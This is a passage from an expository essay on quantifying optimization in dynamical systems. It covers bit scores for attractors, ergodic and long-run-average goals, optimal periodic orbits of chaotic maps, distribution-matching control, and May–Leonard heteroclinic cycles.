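bits = −log₂(share of outcomes at least as good as the actual one).

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of someone who achieves the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight, or a quarter, are at least that good, so the score is 2 bits. For a target set, one can rank all its states equally and above all others. The share of states at least as good as those in the target is then the fraction of the space that the target occupies.

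This scale needs no threshold for "small". A target that leaves out one state in a billion scores about 1.4 billionths of a bit, and a target that includes half the states scores one bit. But a target with zero volume would score infinitely many bits. A commenter on Alex Altair's *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023) discusses a similar case of a process that hits one exact number in a continuous range.

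Counting boxes of a fixed size avoids the infinity. The following calculation comes from none of these essays, and it rests on three assumptions. The space of possibilities is a cube that is just large enough to hold the target. Beforehand, the state is equally likely to be in any box. And the side of a box is a chosen fraction ε of the side of the cube. With n variables the cube contains (1/ε)ⁿ boxes, of which the target occupies about (1/ε)^D. Leaving out constant factors, the score is therefore

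bits ≈ (n − D) log₂(1/ε).

In three dimensions, dividing each side of the cube into a thousand equal parts gives a billion boxes. A fixed point occupies one of them and a limit cycle about a thousand. The Lorenz attractor occupies about 1.5 million, or one box in 650. The table adds four systems for which Datseris and colleagues list Kaplan–Yorke dimensions.

| Target | Variables | Dimension | Bits |
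|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed point | 3 | 0 | 30 |
| Limit cycle | 3 | 1 | 20 |
| Lorenz attractor | 3 | 2.06 | 9 |
| Lorenz-96 weather model, 8 sites | 8 | 6.91 | 11 |
| Lorenz-96 weather model, 32 sites | 32 | 27.68 | 43 |
| Eight coupled logistic maps | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation | 101 | 31.76 | 690 |

Steering the Lorenz system onto one of its periodic orbits therefore raises the score from about 9 bits to about 20. The Lorenz attractor still scores about 6 bits if the proven bound of 2.40 is used instead of the conjectured dimension. But a chaotic attractor is not always a small target. The coupled logistic maps have an attractor with the same dimension as the whole space, so reaching it excludes almost nothing by this measure.

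The omitted constants matter less as the resolution gets finer. For example, a winding limit cycle four times as long as another occupies about four times as many boxes, which reduces a total of 20 bits by two.

Locating an arbitrary state in the three-dimensional cube to the nearest thousandth takes 30 bits of information. If the system is known to be on its limit cycle, only its phase is uncertain, and 10 bits are enough to specify it. Locating a state on the Lorenz attractor takes about 21 bits.

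### Where trajectories spend their time

The natural measure of an attractor assigns to each region the share of time that typical trajectories spend there. A trajectory that starts exactly on an unstable periodic orbit stays on it forever and divides its time among regions quite differently, but all such starting states together have zero volume.

To prove that a chaotic attractor has a natural measure, mathematicians often look for an SRB measure, named after Yakov Sinai, Ruelle and Bowen. It is spread smoothly along the directions in which the motion stretches, but may be fractal across them. Under fairly mild conditions, a positive volume of starting states leads to trajectories that divide their time among regions in the proportions given by the measure, so a randomly placed system has a nonzero chance of doing the same. Tucker's theorem also shows that the Lorenz attractor has exactly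 one SRB measure.

Trajectories may spend most of their time in a small part of the attractor. Farmer and colleagues study a family of maps for which the share of time spent in each part can be calculated by hand. One of these maps cuts a square horizontally at nine tenths of its height. It squeezes the lower piece to half its width, stretches it to the full height of the square, and places it on the left. It does the same with the upper piece but places it on the right. Each iteration repeats these steps.

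The two pieces always fill the square, so the attractor is the entire square. It has a box-counting dimension of 2 and scores no bits. But typical trajectories spend 90 per cent of their time in the left half.

The same division occurs again at every smaller scale. After two steps, the four vertical strips, from left to right, hold 81, 9, 9 and 1 per cent of the time. After ten steps there are 1,024 strips, each about a thousandth of the square wide, and trajectories spend 93 per cent of their time in just 56 of them. Each step halves the width of the strips and adds

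0.9 ln(1/0.9) + 0.1 ln 10 = 0.325

to the information needed to say which strip the state is in. Dividing by ln 2 gives 0.47, and the vertical direction, in which the time is evenly spread, adds 1. The information dimension is therefore 1.47, and the score rises from 0 to 5.3 bits. The Kaplan–Yorke formula also gives 1.47, because the exponents are 0.325 and −0.693.

Another way to measure the target is to count the fewest boxes in which the system spends a given fraction of its time, such as 99 per cent. For maps of this type, Farmer and colleagues show that the smaller dimension sets how fast this count grows as the boxes shrink, for every fraction below one. Leaving out the least-visited boxes, even if they account for only a thousandth of the time, therefore lowers the dimension from 2 to 1.47 once the boxes are small enough.

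Farmer and colleagues' other example is a map that Sinai studied. Its attractor is also a whole square when one parameter is small. The computed trajectory concentrates in narrow diagonal bands, and magnification shows that each band consists of narrower ones. A trajectory may eventually come close to every point of the square, but this could take an extremely long time. They therefore consider the dimension of the natural measure more important than the dimension of the attractor itself.

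Flint's target is a set, so the box-counting dimension fits his definition more literally, but it can make the target look much larger than the region where an observer would find the system. For the Lorenz attractor, the choice of dimension makes little difference, since estimates of 2.05 and 2.06 give scores that differ by only a tenth of a bit.

### Coordinates and expectations

The number of bits depends on how one describes the system. Suppose a pendulum clock keeps its swing between 10.0 and 10.1 per cent of the widest swing its case allows. This range is a thousandth of all possible swings and scores 10 bits. The energy of a small swing is proportional to the square of its width, so in terms of energy the same target covers about 0.0002 of the possible range and scores 12.3 bits.

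Dimension is more stable, because a smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse stretches or shrinks small boxes by limited factors. This changes N(ε) by at most a constant factor and leaves the exponent D the same. Ott, Withers and Yorke (1984) examined changes of variables that are differentiable except at a finite number of points. They found that only some of the proposed dimensions stay the same under these changes, and suggested reserving the word "dimension" for those.

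The choice of variables can matter far more than the choice of scale. The 101 variables in the table's last row come from replacing a continuous curve with values on a grid. A finer grid adds variables without adding much to the attractor's dimension, so the score grows with the number of grid points. Flint's billiard table is a more extreme case. Its resting arrangements score almost nothing if the state includes only positions. Adding velocities raises the score to about 319 bits, far more than the Lorenz attractor's, because being at rest fixes 32 of the 64 numbers.

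Measuring optimization also depends on what one expects without it. Altair imagines probes landing on a foggy planet and rolling to the bottoms of craters. This would surprise someone who expects each probe to stay roughly where it lands, but not someone with a map of the craters. He concludes that there is not always an objective way to measure optimization. In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one reader argues that finding the right default distribution is essentially the whole problem. Another objects that nothing would ever be an optimizer to an observer who knew everything. Altair replies that the measure concerns how surprising an outcome would be if no optimization were taking place.

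For attractors, the corresponding assumption is a uniform distribution over a cube, whose size is arbitrary. The basin of the Lorenz attractor cannot determine that size, because it extends without limit in every direction and no uniform distribution exists on an infinite volume. Doubling the side of the cube while keeping the boxes the same size adds three bits to every score, so comparing two targets in the same space is safer than interpreting either score alone. At a resolution of one thousandth, a fixed point scores about 10 bits more than a limit cycle whatever the size of the cube, and a smooth change of coordinates alters that difference only by a constant.

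The number of bits also doesn't depend on how quickly a system reaches its target, so it is the same for the slow and fast versions of the circular limit cycle.

### Estimates from measurements

When a real system's equations are unknown, the attractor's dimension D has to be estimated from data, and errors in the estimate can change the score greatly. Suppose the estimate relies on pairs of measured states closer together than a tenth of the attractor's width. N states form about N²/2 pairs, and roughly (1/10)^D of those are that close. If D is larger than 2 log₁₀ N, hardly any close pairs exist and the estimate comes out too low. This limit, which Datseris and colleagues attribute to Jean-Pierre Eckmann and David Ruelle, is 6 for a thousand states and 10 for 100,000. An estimate of 10 for the 32-site weather model would raise its score from 43 bits to 219.

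Noise causes the opposite error, because random scatter fills every dimension. Datseris and colleagues added 5 per cent noise to data from the Rössler system, a chaotic system with three variables and a dimension of about 1.9. Over most of the range of distances, the correlation method gave about 3, the dimension of the noise. Using that estimate would reduce the score from 11 bits to zero.

Researchers once claimed that the entire climate had an attractor of dimension about 3, a claim that Datseris and colleagues describe as incorrect. They also applied a newer method, based on the statistics of rare close approaches, to stock-market index data. They tested the results for significance in four ways and still obtained "significant" low dimensions, although such data are unlikely to come from a simple deterministic system. They conclude that the method alone is not enough to show that a system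 has a low dimension.

To check whether a long recording reflects a single attractor, one can estimate the dimension separately for successive segments and for interleaved samples, such as every tenth measurement. If the estimates differ between segments but match between interleaved samples, the system was probably changing during the recording, and there may be no single attractor to measure.

### Small sets and simple descriptions

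A small target can still be a poor candidate for a goal if it is hard to describe. A thousand boxes chosen at random from the billion in the cube occupy as much space as a limit cycle and score the same 20 bits, but listing them takes about 21,000 bits. Describing a circle takes about 60 bits, 10 for each of the six numbers that fix its centre, radius and orientation. A large target can also be very easy to describe, such as the half of the cube where the first variable is positive.

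This difference bears on the complaint that an observer could watch any system, note the boxes it visits and declare them its target. Yudkowsky's essay *Measuring Optimization Power* offers a partial safeguard. It proposes that a description of what a mind wants should shorten the total description of what happens. If the system is on a known circle, each observation of its state takes 20 fewer bits to record, so about three widely spaced observations offset the 60 bits needed to describe the circle. Offsetting the description of the random collection takes more than a thousand observations.

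One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggests replacing the default distribution with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given description. This would favour the circle over the random boxes. It would also favour the Lorenz attractor, since a short program can generate its 1.5 million boxes from three equations. However, no general procedure can calculate this length for every description.

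A small target with a simple description is not enough for optimization. A satellite's orbit is as thin as a limit cycle and just as easy to describe, but the satellite does not return to it after a push.

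## Goals stated as long-run averages or distributions

Some goals concern a whole trajectory rather than a set of states, so no single state can meet them. A factory owner, for example, may want a high average output and not care which states the machinery passes through to produce it. A search team may want its drone to spend most of its time where a missing hiker is likely to be.

### Time averages and the ergodic theorem

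Take any quantity f that depends on the state, such as the temperature of a room. Its average over the first T units of time is

(1/T) ∫ f(x(t)) dt, with t running from 0 to T,

and its long-run average is the limit of this number as T grows. On a limit cycle, the long-run average equals the average over one period. A push that makes the oscillator permanently late does not change it.

A chaotic trajectory never repeats, so it is less obvious that its averages settle or that different trajectories have the same averages. The ergodic theorem, which George Birkhoff proved in 1931, addresses both questions. *Ergodic optimization of Birkhoff averages and Lyapunov exponents* (Bochi, 2017) states it for invariant measures, which distribute a total weight of 1 over the state space in a way that the motion preserves. For almost every starting state, as judged by such a measure, the time average of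 f settles to a limit. If the measure is also ergodic, meaning it is not a mixture of two different invariant measures, the limit is the same for almost every starting state and equals the average of f over the state space, weighted by the measure.

The theorem alone does not cover starting states outside the attractor, because the measure gives them no weight. For systems with a natural measure, though, the same average also holds for typical starting states in the basin. (Some trajectories have averages that never settle.)

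In Lorenz's simplified map of peaks, typical trajectories spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, so their long-run average is ½. Individual peaks soon become unpredictable, but the average of the first 10,000 typically lies within 0.003 of ½, whatever the first peak was.

A system can reach a target average without correcting anything. Suppose a factory loses 50 tonnes of output to a fire and then produces at the same rate as before. Its average over 100 days is half a tonne per day lower than it would have been, but over 10,000 days it is only 5 kilograms per day lower. The factory never makes up the lost output, but the effect on the average shrinks because the loss is spread over more days.

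### When the best average requires motion

Suppose a machine has three states. In state A, it receives a reward of 1 per step and can stay or move to B. In B, it receives 0 and must move to C, where it receives 3 and must return to B. Staying in A gives an average reward of 1 per step, while alternating between B and C gives 1.5.

This is a small average-reward decision problem. In the general version, the next state may also depend on chance, and the task is to find a policy (a rule for choosing an action in each state) with the highest expected long-run average reward.

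To prove that no policy earns more than 1.5 here, give each state a number h that reflects how well placed the machine is: 0 for A and B, and 1.5 for C. Now add the change in h to the reward at each step:

- A to A: 1 + 0 = 1
- A to B: 1 + 0 = 1
- B to C: 0 + 1.5 = 1.5
- C to B: 3 − 1.5 = 1.5

No step gives more than 1.5. Over a long run, the changes in h add up to the difference between its last and first values, which is never more than 1.5, so they don't affect the long-run average.

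A controller that maximizes the average moves the machine from A to the cycle, and does so again if someone puts the machine back in A. The cycle is therefore a target in Flint's sense. The goal does not determine the timing, because the average is the same whether the machine is in B on even or odd steps.

### Optimal periodic control

Engineers have improved chemical reactors using optimal periodic control, the search for a repeating pattern of inputs that gives the best average result. It can beat the best steady operation only if the system is nonlinear. For example, if the output is the square of the input, a constant input of 1 gives an output of 1, but alternating equally between 0 and 2 gives an average output of 2. If the output were proportional to the input, both would give the same average.

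*Robust optimization of periodically operated nonlinear uncertain processes* (2013) cites 1966 work in which Douglas and Rippin showed that varying the feed periodically could improve a stirred-tank reactor. A reactor that oscillates on its own can also have a higher average product concentration than the same reactor in a steady state.

Seidel, Nikolić and colleagues (2021), in *Optimization of Methanol Synthesis under Forced Periodic Operation*, compared the best cycle with the best steady state in a model of a laboratory methanol reactor. They varied the carbon monoxide concentration and total flow at the inlet as cosine waves, and optimized the size, frequency and relative timing of the waves. The best steady operation that turned 61 per cent of the carbon into methanol produced 336 millimoles per minute per kilogram of catalyst, and cycling increased this by about 24 per cent. At a yield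 of 52 per cent, steady production was 413 millimoles and cycling increased it by about 15 per cent. These gains were calculated rather than measured, although the underlying model agreed well with experiments. Faster cycles gave larger gains, but the researchers excluded periods below 18 seconds as impractical.

An experiment with propane shows why cycling can help. In *Linking electrocatalytic turnover to elementary step rates in hydrocarbon fuel oxidation*, Zielinski, Lucky and Schreier (2025) studied the oxidation of propane on a platinum electrode. Propane first sticks to the metal, then breaks up into carbon monoxide, which turns into carbon dioxide. Propane sticks fastest at 0.4 volts, but the best constant voltage for the whole process is 0.7 volts, at which every step runs below its top speed. Alternating the voltage let the researchers favour different steps in turn, and the reaction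 ran faster than at any constant voltage.

In a model of water treatment by microorganisms, Bayen, Rapaport and Tani found that periodic operation removes more pollution than steady operation only if the organisms' growth meets certain conditions.

### The best orbits of a chaotic system

A chaotic attractor contains many trajectories with different averages. In the simplified map of peaks, typical trajectories average ½, the trajectory that alternates between 2/5 and 4/5 averages 3/5, and the one that stays at 2/3 averages 2/3. No trajectory averages more than 2/3. To prove this, let h be a third of the peak height m. Adding the change in h from one peak to the next to m gives 2/3 if m is at least ½. If m is less than ½, the sum is 4m/3, which is less than 2/3. As in the three-state machine, the changes in h don't affect the long-run average.

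In *Optimal Periodic Orbits of Chaotic Systems Occur at Low Period*, Hunt and Ott (1996) asked which trajectories maximize the average of a smooth function of the state. Their numerical experiments indicated that these are typically unstable periodic orbits with short periods. If the function depends on an adjustable parameter, the share of parameter values for which the best orbit has period p or longer shrinks exponentially as p grows.

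An example that Hunt and Ott and several others studied uses a map that doubles a number x between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part. The function to maximize is cos(2π(x − γ)), where γ is a parameter. A typical trajectory averages 0, but the best one depends on γ:

| γ | Best trajectory | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | stay at 0 | 1 |
| 0.31 | 1/7, 2/7, 4/7, repeat | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 1/3, 2/3, repeat | 0.5 |

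Staying at 0 is best for about 30 per cent of values of γ, and the two-step cycle is best for another 16 per cent. According to Bochi, Thierry Bousch proved that the best trajectories in this family always belong to one class, whose members are periodic except at rare values of γ.

One reason to expect the best orbit to be short is that a long orbit often returns close to an earlier state before it closes. Cutting it there and closing each piece gives two shorter orbits. If the long orbit averages 0.55, two pieces of equal length might average 0.6 and 0.5, so the better piece has a higher average than the whole. But closing the pieces changes their averages slightly, and if the pieces are almost equally good, this change can determine which orbit is best.

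In *Comment on "Optimal Periodic Orbits of Chaotic Systems"*, Zoldi and Greenside (1997) gave a counterexample based on the average heat transport on 718 periodic orbits of the Lorenz system. In units where a layer without circulation has a heat transport of 1, the chaotic attractor averages 2.68. The shortest orbits averaged less, and the highest averages came from long orbits that linger near one of the two steady circulations. One orbit with a period of 9.82 time units averaged 2.75. The steady circulations themselves average 2.93, so in this case a constant state gives the best average.

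Yang, Hunt and Ott (2000) extended the original work to systems that evolve continuously. They found that the best average often occurs at an unstable steady state embedded in the attractor, but that longer orbits can be best when the attractor is close to a sudden change called a crisis. In the Lorenz system, the steady circulations lie outside the attractor, so a trajectory on the attractor can only approach their score.

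*Bounding averages rigorously using semidefinite programming* (2016) examined the averages of 18 products of the Lorenz variables, such as x⁴ and y²z. Ten of them appear to have their highest averages on the same short orbit, which goes once around each steady circulation. For these ten, the paper proves upper bounds within 1 per cent of the averages on that orbit. Some products of higher degree have their highest averages on longer orbits.

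The best orbits are unstable, so a chaotic system left alone will not stay on one. A controller that uses tiny adjustments to hold the simplified map at its repeating peak raises the average from ½ to 2/3. To find such orbits in other systems, Lakshmi, Fantuzzi and colleagues add a control term that makes the best orbit less unstable, locate the orbit in the controlled system, and then gradually remove the control (*Finding unstable periodic orbits*, 2021).

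### What mathematicians have proved

Hunt and Ott's conjecture uses "typical" in the sense of probability, but the first general proof, published by Gonzalo Contreras in 2016, used a different sense. It applies to expanding maps, such as the doubling map, and to Lipschitz functions, whose values at any two states differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between them. Contreras proved that any such function can be changed by an arbitrarily small amount so that its best trajectory is a single periodic orbit, and that this orbit remains the best if the function changes slightly again. Other mathematicians extended the theorem to all uniformly hyperbolic systems, a class that includes Axiom A attractors but not the Lorenz attractor.

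In *Typical periodic optimization for dynamical systems*, Huang, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026) extend the result to every sofic shift, a system whose states are the sequences of symbols read off by following arrows through a finite diagram. They also construct the first system in which the result fails even though periodic orbits can approximate the averages of every other motion. In that system, a motion that never repeats is best for some function and for all functions close enough to it.

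These theorems do not show that a randomly chosen function has a periodic best orbit. The set of functions they describe is open and dense, but such a set can have a small probability. For instance, an open set can contain points in every part of an interval and still cover only a thousandth of its length.

Hao, Koval and Li (2026), in *Prevalence of the periodicity of maximizing measures*, prove a probabilistic version for subshifts of finite type, which contain all symbol sequences that avoid a finite list of forbidden patterns. They show how to draw a random function so that adding it to any given Lipschitz function gives, with probability 1, a function with a periodic best orbit. Their proof develops the idea of cutting orbits. If one half of a long orbit visits certain patterns more often than the other half, a random change will probably make one half clearly better, and closing that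 half into an orbit gives a better orbit than the original. The theorem does not bound the length of the best orbit, so Hunt and Ott's exponential estimate remains unproved.

### Distributions as goals

Very different behaviours can have the same long-run average. A robot that always moves at 1 metre per second has the same mean speed as one that spends half its time at rest and half at 2 metres per second, but only the second breaks a speed limit of 1.5 metres per second. One way to rule out such unwanted behaviour is to specify a whole distribution, that is, how much time the robot should spend at each speed or in each place.

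In ergodic coverage, the goal is for a robot to divide its time among regions in proportion to a target distribution. George Mathew and Igor Mezić introduced a measure of how far a path is from this goal, which *Ergodic Coverage In Constrained Environments Using Stochastic Trajectory Optimization* (2017) applies to robots that must avoid obstacles. The measure represents both the robot's record of visits and the target as sums of waves across the area. If c is the strength of a wave in the record and q its strength in the target, the mismatch is

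E = the sum of w(c − q)² over all waves,

where the weight w is smaller for shorter waves. Broad imbalances therefore count more than fine detail. In the method that *Scalable Approach to Uncertainty Quantification and Robust Design of Interconnected Dynamical Systems* (2011) describes, the robots always steer so that the mismatch falls as fast as possible, and the gaps between their paths narrow over time.

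Such a controller compensates for disturbances, unlike the factory after the fire. If wind holds a drone over one valley for an hour, that valley's share of the record becomes too large and the drone spends the following hours elsewhere. This is an optimizing system in Flint's sense only if the state includes the record of visits. The target is then the set of states in which the record matches the desired distribution.

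In reinforcement learning, a program improves its policy by trial and error, and its goal can also be a distribution. *Learning To Sample From Diffusion Models Via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes state-marginal matching, which searches for a policy that visits each state as often as an expert does. The paper applies the idea to diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise. *Markov Decision Processes of the Third Kind* (2026) instead describes how to train a policy so that its total reward follows a chosen distribution.

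Reaching a distribution does not guarantee staying there. Earlier researchers had already defined stability for distributions, and Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissimilarity-Based Markov Decision Processes for Stabilizing State Distributions*, build on that work and add guarantees for policies learned from data. Their policy chooses its actions according to the current distribution of states, and its cost can be the difference between that distribution and the target. They prove that the best policy makes the target distribution asymptotically stable if three main conditions hold:

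- The policy keeps the distribution at the target once it is there.
- The cost of each step is at least some increasing function of the difference from the target.
- The total future cost is small whenever that difference is small.

The researchers also tested the approach on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Giving the robot's policy information about the recent distribution of speeds, and rewarding it for matching the target, improved control of that distribution. However, they checked their stability guarantees only in a simple linear example, not for the robot's learned policies.

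Shen and colleagues consider the distribution across many runs at one moment, whereas ergodic coverage concerns the record of one run over time. The two differ for a cycle. If a thousand copies of the three-state machine start in B, all of them are in B at every even step and in C at every odd step. Each copy's record approaches an even split between B and C, but the distribution across copies never converges.

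### The order of visits

A target distribution does not specify the order of visits. Suppose a search drone should spend 80 per cent of its time over the northern half of a forest and 20 per cent over the southern half. It could search the north for eight hours and then the south for two, or it could alternate between eight minutes in the north and two in the south. Both plans give the same shares after ten hours, but under the first, a hiker in the south waits eight hours for the drone.

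The number of possible orders grows quickly with the number of visits. Ten visits to each of two places can occur in 184,756 orders. Specifying how often each place follows each other place rules out some orders, but may leave more than one. For example, the closed routes ABACABAC and ABABACAC both go from A to B, B to A, A to C and C to A twice each.

Specifying the frequencies of longer patterns reduces the choice of paths further. Hao and colleagues prove an upper limit on the number of paths that share the same endpoints and the same frequencies of all patterns of a given length. For paths of 1,000 steps and patterns of 101 symbols, the limit is about 10³³, compared with about 10³⁰¹ possible two-symbol sequences of that length.

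### Averages that leave out a disaster

Suppose that the three-state machine loses 1,000 per step for its first million steps and then alternates between B and C forever. Its long-run average is still 1.5, because a finite loss divided by an ever longer time shrinks to zero. The same is true of any finite disaster from which the system fully recovers. (If the system does not recover, its average falls too.)

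Discounting gives early steps more weight. *Flow Matching Policy Optimization with Mirror Descent and Entropy Constraints* (2026) uses the standard definition of discounted value, which is the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, here called the discount factor, is below 1. With a factor of 0.99, the first 100 steps carry about 63 per cent of the total weight, so an early disaster matters a great deal.

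But discounting can also change which behaviour is best. In the three-state machine, alternating from B onward has a higher discounted value than staying in A only if the discount factor is above ½. If the machine first had to spend ten steps without reward getting to B, the factor would need to exceed about 0.96. Discounting also gives almost no weight to large losses far in the future. With a factor of 0.99, losing 1,000 at every step from step 2,000 onward reduces the value by only about 0.0002.

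These problems shrink as the discount factor approaches 1. If a decision problem has finitely many states and actions, some policy is best for every discount factor close enough to 1. That policy achieves the best long-run average without unnecessary losses at the start.

Another option is to judge the result after a fixed time. *Flow Matching Ergodic Coverage* (2025) notes that a robot can match its target distribution exactly only in the limit of infinite time, so in practice engineers minimize the mismatch over a finite path. This counts early losses in full, but the best plan may depend on the deadline. If the machine has four steps and can start in A or B, the best plan is to start in B and alternate, which earns 6. With five steps, it is better to spend one step in A first, which earns 7 in total.

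*Ergodic Trajectory Design by Learned Pushforward Maps* (2026) argues that the long-run goal is more meaningful for missions without a fixed end, such as continuous monitoring by drones. A finite-time goal clearly suits a ten-hour search for a lost hiker better.

### The ergodicity objection

*Defining optimization*, a page on the wiki of the research group Dovetail, suggests that optimization is in some sense impossible in ergodic systems, because every trajectory eventually spreads out over the state space.

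Whether this objection is right depends on where the trajectories spread. Suppose a map stretches a square of starting states to twice its width, squeezes it to half its height, then cuts it in two and stacks the halves to form a square again. Repeating the map spreads any small cloud of states ever more evenly over the square, a property called mixing. The cloud's area never changes, and a typical trajectory spends a thousandth of its time in any region that covers a thousandth of the square. The system can't be kept in any small region, so the objection is correct for sets of states.

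A second version instead squeezes the square to a third of its height and places the two halves at the top and bottom, with a gap between them. The area that the states occupy shrinks by a third at each step, and after 20 steps it is about 0.03 per cent of the square. The states approach a strange attractor made of infinitely many horizontal lines, with a dimension of 1.63. The sideways motion is the same chaotic motion as in the first version, and the motion on the attractor is also ergodic. But the trajectories spread out only over the attractor, which has zero area.

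Ergodic motion does not have to spread out a group of nearby states. Motion on a limit cycle is ergodic because all trajectories on the cycle have the same long-run averages, but states that start close together on it stay close together.

The objection is harder to answer for a closed physical system. If we track every molecule of a clock, its weight and the air in a sealed box, volume in state space never shrinks, so there is no attractor. The pendulum still returns to its usual swing after a bump as long as the weight is sinking, because the energy the pendulum loses spreads among the surrounding molecules. The wiki page's answer is that optimization can be a temporary property of a trajectory, which agrees with Flint's suggestion to consider behaviour only up to some finite time.

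If the target is a distribution, a system can reach it by spreading out. In the first version of the square, almost any smooth cloud of starting states approaches the same even distribution. Perfume released in a sealed room also spreads out until it is roughly even. If Flint's definition is applied to distributions instead of states, the perfume is an optimizing system, since it moves from many starting distributions toward one. A drone that divides its time 80 to 20 between two halves of a forest is a better candidate for an optimizing system, because undirected wandering would be unlikely to produce that division.

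## Targets visited in sequence

A target distribution does not specify the order in which a system visits places or states. Other systems visit them in a fixed order, although the length of each visit keeps changing. The standard example is a model of three competing species that Robert May and Warren Leonard published in 1975.

### Three competitors that take turns

Let a, b and c be the sizes of the three populations, in units where each species would settle at 1 if it lived alone. The equations are

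da/dt = a(1 − a − αb − βc),
db/dt = b(1 − b − αc − βa),
dc/dt = c(1 − c − αa − βb).

Suppose α is 1.3, β is 0.8, and only the first species is present, at a = 1. If a few members of the second species arrive, their number grows at the rate 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. A few members of the third species would die out, because their rate is 1 − 1.3 = −0.3. So the second species takes over. By the same arithmetic, the third then replaces the second, and the first replaces the third.

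Each state with a single species is a saddle, a fixed point that attracts from some directions and repels in another. Trajectories lead from the first saddle to the second, from the second to the third, and from the third back to the first. Together with the saddles, they form a heteroclinic cycle. Along each connecting trajectory one species is absent, and an absent species stays absent, so small changes in the coefficients don't break the connections.

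The cycle attracts nearby states if contraction at the saddles is stronger than expansion, meaning here that the loser declines faster than the invader grows. *Stability of oscillations in the spatially extended May-Leonard model* (Sorin, Nepomnyashchy and Volpert, 2025) gives the condition as α + β > 2. With 1.3 and 0.8 the sum is 2.1, and nearly every starting state with all three species present approaches the cycle. If the sum is below 2, the three species instead settle at equal, constant numbers.

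At exactly 2, the trajectories approach a flat triangular surface filled with nested closed orbits. The product abc is constant along each orbit. A push along the surface moves the populations from one orbit to another, and nothing brings them back, as with the satellite.

*Seasonal Forcing in Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Dynamics* (2026) models populations whose strength of competition switches between seasons. Depending on how long each season lasts, the populations may lock to the seasonal rhythm, vary chaotically or approach the heteroclinic cycle.

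### Why the average never settles

While the first species dominates for a time T, the third shrinks at a rate of 0.3, to about e^(−0.3T) of its full size. When the second species takes over, the third starts growing from that level at a rate of 0.2, so it needs 0.3T/0.2 = 1.5T to become common. Each stay near a saddle therefore lasts about 1.5 times as long as the one before. If the first stay lasts 20 time units, the next three last 30, 45 and 67.5. The eighth lasts about 342, and during it one species falls to about 3 × 10^(−45) of its full size.

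The motion has no period, since each circuit takes about 3.4 times as long as the last. It has no long-run average either, because each stay is 50 per cent longer than the one before and so makes up about a third of the total time elapsed when it ends. The first species has dominated for about 47 per cent of the time at the end of each of its own stays. That share falls to 32 per cent by the end of the second species' stay and 21 per cent by the end of the third's, then returns to 47 per cent. These swings never get smaller, although each takes longer than the last.

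Mathematicians call this historic behaviour. Labouriau and Rodrigues prove in *On Takens' Last Problem* (2016) that near certain heteroclinic cycles the running average keeps moving around the edge of a polygon. Their result extends earlier ones by Andrea Gaunersdorfer and Floris Takens. The ergodic theorem does not rule out historic behaviour, because invariant measures in the three-species model give weight only to fixed points.

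Any small change to the equations removes this behaviour in an example by Rufus Bowen with two saddles in the plane. Takens asked whether the failure of averages to settle could persist under small changes, for a positive volume of starting states. Labouriau and Rodrigues answer yes for differential equations in three dimensions, but in a limited sense. Equations with this behaviour lie arbitrarily close to every equation in some open set, though not every equation in the set need have it. In population models the cycle is more durable, because no realistic change to the coefficients brings an absent species back.

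A goal stated as a long-run average is therefore undefined for the three-species system. The first species' measured share of the time could be anything from 21 to 47 per cent, depending on when the measurement stopped.

### How noise limits the stays

The stays lengthen only because the losing species becomes rarer each time. If occasional random arrivals keep every species above about a millionth of its full size, the next invader needs at most about ln(10⁶)/0.2 = 69 time units to become common. The stays then stop lengthening at around 69 time units, and a circuit takes about 207. If the arrivals are a thousand times weaker, each stay is only about 35 time units longer.

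*On designing heteroclinic networks from graphs* (2013) gives the general formula for weak noise,

mean stay ≈ (1/λ) ln(h/ζ),

where λ is the rate of expansion at the saddle, ζ is the strength of the noise, and h is the distance from the saddle within which the system counts as staying there. Simulations in *A hierarchical heteroclinic network* (2018) show the same logarithmic dependence, even for a heteroclinic cycle that connects several smaller heteroclinic cycles.

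*Effect of Noise on Excursions To and Back From Infinity* calls the result a "statistical limit cycle", in which individual switches occur at random times but the mean period is well defined. The running average now settles too, and in the symmetric three-species model each species dominates for a third of the time in the long run.

The noise has to bring rare species back. Chance births and deaths can instead drive them extinct. May and Leonard dismissed the endless cycling as biological nonsense because an animal population cannot fall below one individual. In *Heteroclinic cycling and extinction in May-Leonard models with demographic stochasticity*, Barendregt and Thomas (2021) simulated populations with room for about 30 individuals of each species, using the coefficients 0.8 and 1.3. Two of the three species soon died out. They proved that the last species also dies out eventually if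 individuals can die by chance, but survives if individuals die only from competition.

The same problem arises in a political model. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (Topaz, 2025) models people who switch among three strategies. Defenders of democratic institutions do better than disruptors, and disruptors do better than a public that tolerates their behaviour. This public does better than defenders because it avoids the costs of defence and penalizes confrontation. Under a condition on the payoffs, the population approaches a heteroclinic cycle in which disruption repeatedly becomes rare and then widespread. But in simulations with finitely many people, disruption keeps returning only if something reintroduces strategies that have died out.

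### States, paths or order

The share of time the system spends away from the three saddles shrinks to zero, but only in this weaker sense are they a target. They are not an attractor, because at every switch two species are common at once and the system is far from all three saddles, and its distance from them at these moments does not shrink from one circuit to the next.

The whole heteroclinic cycle, including the connecting trajectories, is an attractor for non-negative populations. A typical trajectory with all three species gets closer and closer to this set, during the switches as well as the stays. The whole cycle is the target that fits Flint's definition.

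The order in which the species dominate is the most regular feature of the motion. It is not a set of states, so it can be a target in his sense only if the state includes a record of past visits. Suppose that the second species is at a millionth of its full size when the first takes over, so the stay will last about 69 time units. If a disturbance immediately raises the second species to a thousandth, the stay lasts only half as long. Every later stay is then also about half as long as it would have been, because each is still 1.5 times the one before. The shift in timing therefore keeps growing, whereas the same kind of push on a limit cycle would leave a fixed shift. The species still dominate in the same order.

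A large enough disturbance can disrupt the order. If it moves the populations from a state where the first species dominates to one where the third does, the succession skips the second species once and then resumes as usual. If it removes the second species entirely while the first dominates, the succession ends, because no other species can replace the first.

The same states can also be visited in a different order. Exchanging the values 1.3 and 0.8 reverses the direction of the cycle, which still passes through the same three saddles along nearly the same paths.

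### Winnerless competition

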